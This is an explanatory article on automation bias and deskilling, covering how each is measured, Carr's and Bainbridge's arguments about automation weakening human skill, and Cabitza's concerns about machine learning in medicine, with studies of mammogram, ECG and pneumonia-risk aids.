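# Automation bias and deskilling: how reliance on automated and machine-learning outputs affects human judgement

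## What automation bias and deskilling are, and how each is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an aid's output too much weight and so repeat its errors. An aid is any automated system that gives a person advice, warnings or answers, from an autopilot alert to a chatbot. Deskilling, as most writers on AI now use the term, is the loss of a skill, usually through lack of practice after a machine has taken over the work.

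Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias largely in aviation, while deskilling comes from the sociology of factories and offices. The two are now discussed together most often in medicine, where the automated aid is usually a decision support system, software that advises a professional who makes the final decision. A growing number of these systems are learned models, whose rules come from fitting data by machine learning rather than from a programmer. Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, has argued that automation in general weakens the people who use it. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist in Milan, has raised a similar worry about machine learning in medicine. Testing either argument means measuring separately the mistakes people make while using the aid and what they can still do after it is removed.

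### Errors made while the aid is present

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Linda Skitka sorted automation bias errors into two types. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a closed street despite a sign saying it is closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it.

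Automation complacency means checking a system less because one expects it to work. A driver who relies on a blind-spot warning light, for example, may stop looking over their shoulder and so miss a car when the light fails. Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model centred on attention.

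Over-reliance means following an aid more often than its accuracy warrants. A traveller with decent Spanish who accepts every line from a poor translation app over-relies on it. Under-reliance means following an aid less often than its accuracy warrants, as when a commuter ignores a traffic app that regularly beats the commuter's own guesses. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Reliance is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against measuring reliance with a trust questionnaire, since people may depend on a system they distrust.

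### Two meanings of deskilling

The older meaning of deskilling concerns jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman described how managers who followed the engineer Frederick Taylor collected what skilled workers knew, moved the planning into an office and gave the workers simplified instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Taylor spent twenty-six years on metal-cutting experiments, varying twelve factors such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and reduced the results to a slide rule. Machinists then had to follow instructions based on those results instead of relying on their own experience. The retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024) describes Braverman's book as the widely acknowledged founding text of labour process theory, which studies how employers organise and control work.

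Machinery could have the same effect as Taylor's instructions. Braverman cites a 1949 case from a coal-tar distillery in Lyons, where continuous distillation and better measuring instruments cut the time needed to train a good distiller from about six months to three weeks. He also drew on James Bright, who studied automated plants and ranked machinery on seventeen levels. Bright found that the skill a job required rose over the first four levels, as a worker with a file became a machinist with a power tool, and fell after that.

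A job can be deskilled in this sense without any worker forgetting anything. The distiller who trained for six months may keep all of that knowledge after the new instruments arrive, while the recruit who trained for three weeks never had it. Taylor argued that a labourer who moves up to do part of a machinist's work gains skill. Braverman replied that such promotions mask a long decline in the skill the jobs demand.

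The newer meaning of deskilling concerns people. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review that Cabitza co-wrote, defines it as the decline of skills a professional already has, through reduced practice. The review also describes upskilling inhibition, the failure to acquire a skill because the aid does the work through which a person would have learned it. Other writers call this never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) lists never-skilling alongside mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that seems sound.

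Taxi driving offers an example of each. If on-screen directions let a firm hire drivers who do not know the city, the job has been deskilled in Braverman's sense. A driver with twenty years' experience who can no longer find the station without the directions has lost a skill. A new driver who has always had the directions and never learned the streets shows upskilling inhibition.

Authors switch between the meanings of "deskilling", sometimes within a paragraph. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with a fall in the skill level that a task requires and moves straight to the erosion of doctors' clinical reasoning. Natali and colleagues describe their sense of the term as in line with Braverman's, but the two match only loosely. Shorter training times or narrower job descriptions can support Braverman's claim without showing whether any working doctor has become less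 skilled. The term "deskilling", when unqualified, is best kept for a person's loss of skill.

### Two tests

In an aid-present test, experimenters give people an aid that is wrong on some cases and count how often its errors end up in their answers. People also make mistakes without an aid, so the count needs a comparison, ideally with people who judge the same cases unaided. Another common design has each person answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four possible outcomes when either the person's first answer or the aid's advice is right, but not both. The person can keep a correct answer, wrongly give it up, accept the aid's correction of a wrong answer, or reject that correction.

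Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 that measured reliance against whether the advice was correct. Twenty of them tested novices, so their results may not apply to professionals.

In an aid-absent test, experimenters take the aid away and measure unaided performance, how well the person does the task alone. The score means little until one names the comparison. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposed protocol for studying people who check factual claims with AI help, works through the options:

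- Comparing performance with and without the aid, at the same stage, gives what Trattner calls the tool-removal cost. It measures what the aid contributes at that moment. Someone who scores 90 with an aid and 80 without it may have been an 80 all along.
- Comparing people who practised with the aid and people who practised without it, after a delay and on new items, shows what the aided practice failed to teach. This bears on upskilling inhibition.
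- Comparing people's unaided scores before and after a period of using the aid is what deskilling requires. A group that went without the aid over the same period makes the comparison much stronger, since scores drift for other reasons.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant solved more of the first twelve problems than a control group working alone. After the experimenters withdrew the assistant, these participants solved fewer of the last three problems than the controls and skipped more. But the controls had just practised on twelve problems without help, so the gap could reflect skills the assisted group did not learn, or less willingness to try, as easily as skills it had lost.

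Self-selection can also distort measurements of deskilling. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants chose whether to ask an AI for help. When they later worked alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the raw difference does not establish what effect the help had.

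A high error count on a test taken with an aid does not establish deskilling, because the person may still have the full skill but not have used it. Automation bias can appear within minutes of first using an aid, too soon for a skill to fade. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, distinguish the two by time, describing automation bias as an acute failure of judgement at the bedside and a change in skill as something that builds up over a long period. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They also prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task, which is not necessarily harmful.

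An absence of commission errors also doesn't show that someone's skills are intact. A person who relies for years on an aid that happens to be right will make no commission errors, but may lose the ability to work alone. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) argues that good performance with assistance is a poor guide to what a clinician has learned, because the effort an aid removes can be what makes learning last.

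Over-reliance and deskilling may still make each other worse. Natali and colleagues found that some papers, including one of Cabitza's, describe over-reliance as the cause of deskilling, while others describe it as a consequence. Showing either effect would require tests of both over-reliance and deskilling.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader must decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. The reader alone is right on 80, and an automated aid is right on 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reader alone would be right on 72 of the 90 X-rays the aid gets right and on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong.

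A reader who adopts every answer from the aid gets 90 films right, including 18 that the reader would have got wrong working alone. The reader also repeats all ten of the aid's errors, eight of which they would have avoided alone.

Describing partial deference requires two rates, the rate *a* at which the reader follows right advice and the rate *b* at which the reader follows wrong advice. There are only two possible answers, so a reader who rejects wrong advice gets the film right. If the advice is right on 90 of 100 films, the reader gets 90*a* + 10(1 − *b*) films right. A sceptical reader who follows 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice gets 81 + 5 = 86. A more discerning reader, who rejects 3 of the 90 right recommendations and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, gets 87 + 6 = 93.

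| Reader | Final answer matches right advice (of 90) | Final answer matches wrong advice (of 10) | Films right (of 100) | Aid's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 72 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Defers fully | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 81 | 5 | 86 | 5 |
| Discerning | 87 | 4 | 93 | 6 |

The sceptical reader catches half of the aid's errors but still does worse than someone who accepts every recommendation. The aid gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so checking beats full deference only if the reader rejects wrong advice at more than nine times the rate of right advice. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to prefer a reader who always defers over the sceptical one. But then no one would catch the aid's mistakes, even if it began to fail on a new type of film.

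Skitka's experiment produced the same pattern with real people. Eighty students monitored a simulated flight display, and half of them had an aid that prompted them about events. The aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses over 100 events, and the unaided group averaged 83.68. The aid gave no prompt for six of those events. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while the unaided students missed 0.18.

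The example also shows a problem with how researchers usually count over-reliance. They score every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance, as Raees and Papangelis document. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this leads to contradictions. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid when the two disagree, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the aid. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower.

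The reader and the aid disagree on 26 of the films. The aid is right on 18 of these and the reader on 8. The sceptical reader sides with the aid on 12 of the 26, or 46%. If nothing in the films indicates who is right, the best policy is to side with the aid every time, so this reader under-relies on the aid, even though the reader's final answers include five of its errors. The same reader would score 98 by always knowing when to defer. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into the loss from deferring too often or too seldom and the loss from deferring on the wrong cases.

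The rate at which people agree with an aid doesn't show whether they followed it when it was right or when it was wrong. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, calculate that if an aid is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can fall anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. These measures of reliance suit aids that return a single label, which most earlier experiments used, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A chatbot's answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences, and a user may keep either.

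### Statistical terms and kinds of evidence

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test or reader correctly clears. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. If 30 of 100 aided readers make an error and 15 of 100 unaided readers do, the odds ratio is (30/70) ÷ (15/85), or about 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

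The evidence on automation bias and deskilling comes in several kinds, and each can answer a different question:

- Accident investigations: did deference to an aid, or a faded skill, contribute to a particular disaster?
- Laboratory experiments with faulty aids: how often do people follow wrong advice or miss what the aid misses, and under what conditions?
- Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice: do trained professionals make the same errors in their own field?
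- Audits of learned models and tests of explanations: where do the aids fail, and does an explanation help anyone notice?
- Experiments that take the aid away: does practice with an aid leave people less able to work alone?
- Performance records: did the unaided work of practising professionals get worse after an aid arrived?
- Workplace case studies and surveys: how does the work change, and what do the people doing it believe is happening to their skills?
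- Trials of remedies: which changes to training, design or routine reduce the errors or preserve the skill?

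## Carr's argument that automation weakens the people who use it

Carr (2013), in *All Can Be Lost*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, argued that handing work over to software is convenient but weakens people's attention and skills. He expanded the essay into a book, *The Glass Cage* (2014), whose title plays on "glass cockpits", in which digital screens replaced a plane's dials. The book opens with a January 2013 notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it had evidence that they depended too heavily on autopilots. Carr thinks doctors, accountants, architects and drivers are also coming to depend too heavily on automation.

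### The argument step by step

Carr's reasoning runs through five premises:

1. Automating one part of a task changes the rest of it, including the habits and skills of the person doing it.
2. The person spends less time doing the work and more time watching a machine do it.
3. People who only watch stop paying close attention, and the skills they no longer use decay.
4. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.
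5. The damage stays hidden until the machine fails and the person has to take over.

Carr's first premise is that a labour-saving device changes more of a job than the part it replaces. Scholars of automation call the opposite belief the substitution myth. Carr's example is the Inuit hunters of Igloolik, an island in northern Canada, who once found their way by reading winds, snowdrifts, stars and tides. Younger hunters now follow GPS and stop watching the land. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta told Carr that they travel "blindfolded".

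The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. Carr replies that Whitehead was writing when machines took over narrow, repetitive jobs such as weaving and adding. Software now also does some of the judging and deciding, and may turn its user into a "high-tech clerk" who enters data and watches for failures.

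Carr begins his argument about skill with the generation effect, which psychologists have documented since the late 1970s. People remember a word better when they call it to mind than when they read it. He then describes an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen had two groups play a version of the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle. The player ferries five missionaries and five cannibals across a river, at most three at a time, without ever letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. One group's software highlighted the permitted moves, and the other's gave no help. The helped group started faster, but the unhelped group went on to plan better and make fewer mistakes. When both groups played again eight months later, those who had learned without help finished almost twice as fast as the others. Everyone had begun as a novice, so the gap is evidence of upskilling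 inhibition, but the experiment didn't test whether experts would forget what they already knew.

Carr's workplace evidence is weaker. Australian researchers tested accountants from three international firms. At two of the firms, software recommended which business risks to include in a client's audit file, while accountants at the third picked the risks from a list themselves. Those at the third firm understood the different forms of risk significantly better. But Carr reports no scores from before the software arrived, and firms also differ in how they hire and train accountants.

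The book goes further on navigation, quoting the neuroscientist Véronique Bohbot, who fears that people who follow GPS directions will underuse the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, and develop dementia earlier. Leslie (2015), in *Reign of the robots*, was worried enough to resolve to use his map app only when he had to. Bohbot has found links between how people navigate and how the hippocampus functions, but the earlier onset of dementia is a prediction.

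### The degeneration effect

*The Glass Cage* describes a loop that Carr calls the degeneration effect. Someone who relies on software practises less, becomes less able to manage without it, and so relies on it more. In a sympathetic review, *The Tools of Their Tools*, Selinger and Sadowski (2014) add that such a person adapts less well to new situations. The puzzle experiment and the audit study bear only on whether reliance reduces skill, not on whether lost skill then increases reliance, which the loop also requires.

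Carr illustrates the change with spellcheckers. Early spellcheckers underlined a doubtful word and left the correction to the writer, who got a small spelling lesson each time. Autocorrect fixes the word silently, so the writer doesn't notice the mistake or learn from it. Selinger and Sadowski add a later stage, predictive text, which proposes the next word before the writer has chosen one. They also report anecdotally that their own spelling has got worse when they write by hand.

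But in the *Atlantic* essay Carr also says that people proofread less well when they know a spellchecker is running. The older kind of spellchecker, which he praises as a tutor, could therefore teach someone to spell while causing omission errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Carr's account of monitoring draws on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the expected one.

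Her reasoning starts with the designers, who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. But the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in running it. They also leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which is an arbitrary set of tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

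Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge held that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over because something is wrong, and the job then demands more skill than normal.

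Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. In today's terms, she expected one generation to lose its skills (deskilling) and the next to be kept from developing them (upskilling inhibition).

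She also described a problem that involves no loss of skill. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must take over within seconds lacks that understanding and may act badly even if their skills are intact. Badly handled emergencies, including the air crashes Carr describes, are therefore poor evidence that skills have faded.

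Even a highly motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. The computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. It is hard to see why human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decisions should be good enough to assess them.

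Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because operators who hardly ever have to step in get none of the practice that others get from dealing with alarms all day. Carr's fourth premise uses similar logic, but he also applies it to attention, arguing that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable.

Bainbridge used "deskilled" in the older sense, to describe a job reduced to monitoring, and she thought workers would find the loss of status hard to accept. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

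Her paper relies more on reasoning than on measurement. She cites studies that compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but none that followed the same operators as they fell out of practice. Some of the experiments she reviews also found advantages to automation. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. In another, pilots on autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but in more depth during an emergency with the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things, which is consistent with Whitehead's view.

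### The design Carr recommends

Carr would keep automation, but he recommends software that returns control to users at frequent, irregular intervals, so that they stay alert, knowing they may have to take over at any moment. He would also limit what the software does, leaving people some of the challenging work, and build in exercises that make users repeat difficult tasks. Bainbridge had similarly proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. But she also noted that operators need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. A surprise handover could therefore be risky even if the possibility of one keeps a pilot attentive.

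Some technologists want to remove the person altogether. Kevin Kelly has argued that in the long run people should not fly planes, and the investor Vinod Khosla has argued that software should replace primary-care doctors. Carr answers that every machine eventually breaks down or meets conditions its designers never anticipated. That is a reason to expect full automation to fail sometimes, but it does not show that full automation would fail more often than a person and a machine working together.

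### Whether the safety record refutes Carr

Carr accepts that automation has made flying safer. In a largely favourable review, *The View from the Glass Cage*, Alan Jacobs agrees that complacency, automation bias and faded skills have caused deaths, but thinks a return to full-time manual flying would almost certainly cause more. He also asks how far back anyone would want to go, since the first pilots flew without even an altimeter. In an earlier post for The New Atlantis, Jacobs had suggested that improving the machines might do more for safety than keeping pilots in practice. On this view, the mistake in the Buffalo crash may have been designing the software to hand control back to the crew at all.

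Selinger and Sadowski had already responded to unnamed reviewers who treated the safety record as a refutation. They think these reviewers miss Carr's point that automation changes the relation between pilot and plane. (Selinger had advised Carr on the book.) Flights can become safer even as pilots become weaker. In the fracture example above, the reader who accepted every answer from the aid did better than the reader working alone, and would have done so however far the reader's own skill had declined. But a changed relation is not necessarily worse, and to show that it is, Selinger and Sadowski need Carr's ethical claim that exercising skill is valuable in itself.

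Carr's safety argument can also survive in a narrower form. Jacobs compares automated flying with manual flying, but the FAA was asking pilots of automated planes to fly by hand more often. The overall fall in crashes doesn't show whether that practice prevents accidents. A comparison between manufacturers is more relevant. In MIT Technology Review's *Love of Labor* (2014), the journalist Mattathias Schwartz points out that, by the book's own account, Airbus planes and Boeing's more pilot-oriented ones have nearly identical safety records. This counts against Carr's argument if Boeing's design is supposed to keep pilots sharper. However, Schwartz also reports that a pilot on a typical passenger flight holds the controls for about three minutes, so perhaps neither group gets enough practice for a difference to show.

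### The value of skilled work

Carr's ethical claim is that doing difficult things is part of a good life. "Knowing demands doing," he writes, and he thinks the work itself makes people who they are. In the book's first chapter, he recalls struggling as a teenager with the manual gearbox of a Subaru. He longed for an automatic, got one and felt liberated, then grew bored and missed the gear stick. He connects such experiences with what the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called flow, total absorption in a challenging task.

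Jacobs finds this more compelling than the argument about safety. Even if GPS makes Inuit hunters considerably safer, he writes, they may be worse off as a people, because handing down difficult knowledge binds a community together and acquiring it is deeply satisfying. But in his earlier post he wrote that how much people lose depends on what they do with the freedom they gain. He had just moved to Waco, Texas, and was learning the town by trying different routes to work. He might learn less about it in a self-driving car, or more if he looked out of the window instead of answering email. Schwartz suspects Carr of nostalgia, since paper maps, like GPS, are meant to get people somewhere with as little trouble as possible.

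*The Taming of Tech Criticism* (Morozov, 2015) is much more hostile. Morozov, also a critic of technology, says Carr blames confusion and laziness for choices that people often make because they lack time. He argues that a less intelligent microwave does nothing for someone who would like to cook but has no time, and that cooking elaborate meals and doing without GPS are much easier for people who are rich and don't need to work. He also asks why companies that Carr himself describes as driven by money would build tools that demand more effort from their customers. Carr comes close to conceding this point in the *Atlantic* essay, where he says businesses would rarely sacrifice productivity for learning.

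This is a strong objection to Carr's remedies, especially at work, where an employer usually chooses the software. It does not weaken his claims about attention and skill, because a person who stops practising for lack of time loses as much as one who stops out of laziness. In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, Carr defends the study of how tools shape experience and accuses Morozov of accepting only critics who share his politics, but he does not answer the point about time.

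Carr remarks that automation is eroding the skills of financial professionals, and Morozov also asks why this isn't good news. The ethical claim has a gap here, because a skill's value to the person who has it may not be reason enough to preserve it if the skill mostly harms other people.

### Which claims evidence can test

Carr says nobody can measure the harm from losing effort, engagement or autonomy. Researchers could find out whether people are happier doing skilled work, but not how much safety or convenience that happiness is worth. His claims about attention and skill are easier to test because studies could produce evidence against each of them.

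| Carr's claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People who monitor an aid pay less attention | People using an aid notice the problems it misses as often as people working without one |
| Unused skill decays | After years with an aid, professionals' unaided performance holds up as well as that of colleagues who never had one |
| Automation hampers learning | Novices who train with an aid later do as well alone as those who trained without it |
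| Greater reliability makes people less attentive | People miss the same share of failures whether the aid fails often or rarely |
| The loss shows when the system fails | People who take over from a failed system do as well as those who were in control throughout |

The claim that automation changes the whole task is too general to test this way, because almost any change in how people work after they start using a machine would seem to confirm it.

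### Carr on generative AI

Carr has since extended his argument to chatbots. In August 2025, he republished his 2008 essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" on *Nicholas Carr's Blog*, remarking that companies now sell AI as an intelligence amplifier, just as they once sold the internet. *Commonplace book* (2026), a blog post, quotes him on a subject other than skill, his reading of Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world's resources into paperclips. Carr takes it as a fable about people, who are using up those resources to build AI.

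Carr's May 2025 essay, "The Myth of Automated Learning", is closer to *The Glass Cage*. It cites 2024 surveys in which nearly 90% of college students and more than half of high-school students regularly used chatbots for schoolwork. Nielsen (2025) excerpts its central argument on a page also titled *The Myth of Automated Learning*. Carr worries less about cheating than about students not learning. He argues that a writing assignment is valuable because students have to read the sources, form a thesis and work out an argument, and that the finished paper is only a proxy the teacher uses to judge that work. A chatbot lets students produce the paper without doing the work, so, Carr writes, "a B student can produce A work while turning into a C student."

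The C grade is a prediction of how the student would perform unaided, and either deskilling or upskilling inhibition could lead to that result. Carr's account of how writing teaches is more directly relevant to upskilling inhibition.

In one of Nielsen's excerpts, a student says they can't go ten seconds without the chatbot when doing assignments. The student admits to learning nothing, but is now too far behind to manage without it. This matches the loop Carr described in 2014, although one comment can't show how common it is. A teacher might miss the problem in a take-home paper, but would probably see it in an exam taken without the chatbot.

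## Cabitza's argument about machine learning in medicine

Carr treated doctors as one example among many, but Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) wrote only about doctors using machine-learning aids. Their two-page opinion piece, *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, appeared as a "viewpoint" in the medical journal *JAMA*. The year before, researchers had reported a machine-learning model that was highly accurate at detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. In Inside Precision Medicine's *Looking Beyond the Hype of Machine Learning in Medicine*, Cabitza linked the viewpoint to the attention and hopes such systems were attracting.

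### The four claims

Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini first claim that machine learning could reduce doctors' skills. Relying on an aid is convenient in the short term, but over the years it may leave doctors less able to form their own opinion from a patient's signs and symptoms. They also ask, as a question for research, whether working beside a machine that performs as well as doctors do could erode doctors' confidence and make them hesitate to commit to a diagnosis.

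Cabitza and his coauthors mix the two meanings of deskilling. They define it in Braverman's sense, as a reduction in the level of skill a task requires, but in the next sentence they discuss its effect on what physicians can do.

The second claim is that doctors who rely on a learned model may forget that its data leave out context. The model uses only recorded data, so its output doesn't account for anything unrecorded, such as a patient's state of mind or family situation. Eventually these doctors may lose interest in assessing the whole patient, and then the ability to do it.

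Third, the authors argue that machine learning can hide uncertainty. Doctors often disagree about what a scan or slide shows, partly because some findings are inherently ambiguous. But to train a model, someone has to give each case a "right" label. If three doctors split two to one over an X-ray and the training data keep only the majority's answer, the model learns from that X-ray as if all three had agreed. Tests of the model's accuracy have the same weakness if their labels were made the same way.

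The last claim is that many machine-learning models are black boxes: even the engineers who built them can't easily tell how they reach their outputs. Developers competing on accuracy tend to choose the most opaque kind, neural networks, in which errors are hard to spot. Cabitza and his co-authors welcome research on explaining the outputs but think doctors will still need to get better at judging the aids. An explanation can also raise trust in an aid even when its advice is wrong, a problem known as the white-box paradox.

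The viewpoint ends with a demand that regulators approve these systems only on proof that patients do better than under usual care and that patients and doctors are satisfied, not on accuracy alone.

### What the mammogram study measured

Cabitza and colleagues cite a 14% fall in sensitivity as evidence of deskilling. The fall occurred among the "more discriminating" of 50 mammogram readers when an aid had marked difficult images. The figure comes from *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), which reanalysed an earlier trial. In that trial, 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians each read the same 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. They read each mammogram twice, in random order, once with computer-aided detection (software that marks suspicious spots) and once without. On average,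 the aid made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains for some readers were cancelling out losses for others. They scored the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the aid. They scored each reader's discriminating ability as unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who flagged 80% of the cancers and cleared 80% of the healthy women would score 0.6. They then used regression to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to flag a cancer of a given difficulty with and without the aid, and took the difference as the aid's effect.

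A plot of the results suggested a dividing line at 0.65, with six readers above it and 44 below. The aid raised the 44 readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

| Who read the mammograms | Share of 45 easier cancers caught | Share of 15 difficult cancers caught |
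|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, unaided | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers, unaided | 92% | 40% |
| The aid alone | 82% | 27% |

The "14%" is therefore a fall from about 40% to about 26% among six people, who missed more than a third of the difficult cancers they would otherwise have caught. They made only about 90 readings of those cancers, so the fall amounts to roughly 13 extra misses. The 1.6-point gain is smaller but applies to nearly 2,000 readings, so it amounts to about 32 more cancers flagged.

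The result is also fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they divided the groups after seeing the data, which the confidence intervals don't take into account. They also chose the six for their high scores without the aid, and people chosen for a high score tend to score lower the next time, whatever else has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the fall, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so this is only weak evidence for their view.

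Omission errors are a plausible cause. The aid marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, and a reader might assume an unmarked mammogram is clear. In two other studies by the same group, which included many cancers that the aid failed to mark, radiologists were significantly less sensitive with the aid than without it. In the reanalysis, however, the effect on the six readers was not significant among the unmarked cancers alone.

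The six did better on the difficult cancers when they worked without the aid, so the finding is not evidence of lost skill, whatever its cause.

The aid, the R2 ImageChecker M1000, was also much older than the systems the viewpoint warns about. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. According to its labelling, it did not increase the potential for missed lesions when used as directed. Povyakalo and colleagues note that their results appear to contradict this.

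### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

The viewpoint's other example is a 2003 experiment in which Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked 30 internal medicine residents, doctors in training, to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the recordings came with wrong computer readings, the residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

This is clearer evidence of automation bias than the mammogram study, because the experimenters knew that the computer's readings were wrong. But the viewpoint doesn't mention that the residents' overall accuracy was higher with the computer than without it, as McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) point out in a reply, *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* As in the fracture example, an aid can raise average accuracy while passing on some of its errors.

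*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports the same pattern among more senior trainees in cardiology and other specialties. Correct computer diagnoses raised their accuracy, and incorrect ones substantially reduced it. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) tested 105 residents and found that a wrong computer reading changed which treatment they chose but not how they interpreted the recording.

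Such errors can affect patients' treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whom the software had diagnosed with one of these two heart-rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors did not correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received anti-clotting drugs they should not have had.

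These studies all examine how doctors perform when they can see the computer's reading. The 57% in Tsai's experiment is the residents' score without one, but nobody knows whether they had ever scored higher. Since residents are still learning, the more relevant worry is upskilling inhibition, which cannot be measured with this design either. Tsai's software, like the mammogram aid, predates the machine-learning models that prompted Cabitza's viewpoint.

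### Why asthma looked protective

The viewpoint's claims about context and opacity rely on a pneumonia model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The work began in the mid-1990s with an American project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, a common measure of accuracy. Logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each risk factor a weight, scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with real patients.

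They did so because of a third program, less accurate than the neural networks, which learned rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of death. This was true in the data. Cabitza and colleagues give death rates of 5.4% for patients with asthma and 11.3% for those without. (These figures are not in the 2015 paper. The viewpoint thanks Caruana for unpublished results, which are probably the source.)

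Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Treatment there was so effective that these patients died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The model estimated the risk of death for patients with asthma *who receive the usual care*, but to decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know the risk for patients with asthma *who are sent home*. If hospitals had sent these patients home because their predicted risk was low, they would have withheld the treatment that made it low. Caruana (2022) notes that the model would suit a health insurer but would need repair before it could guide treatment.

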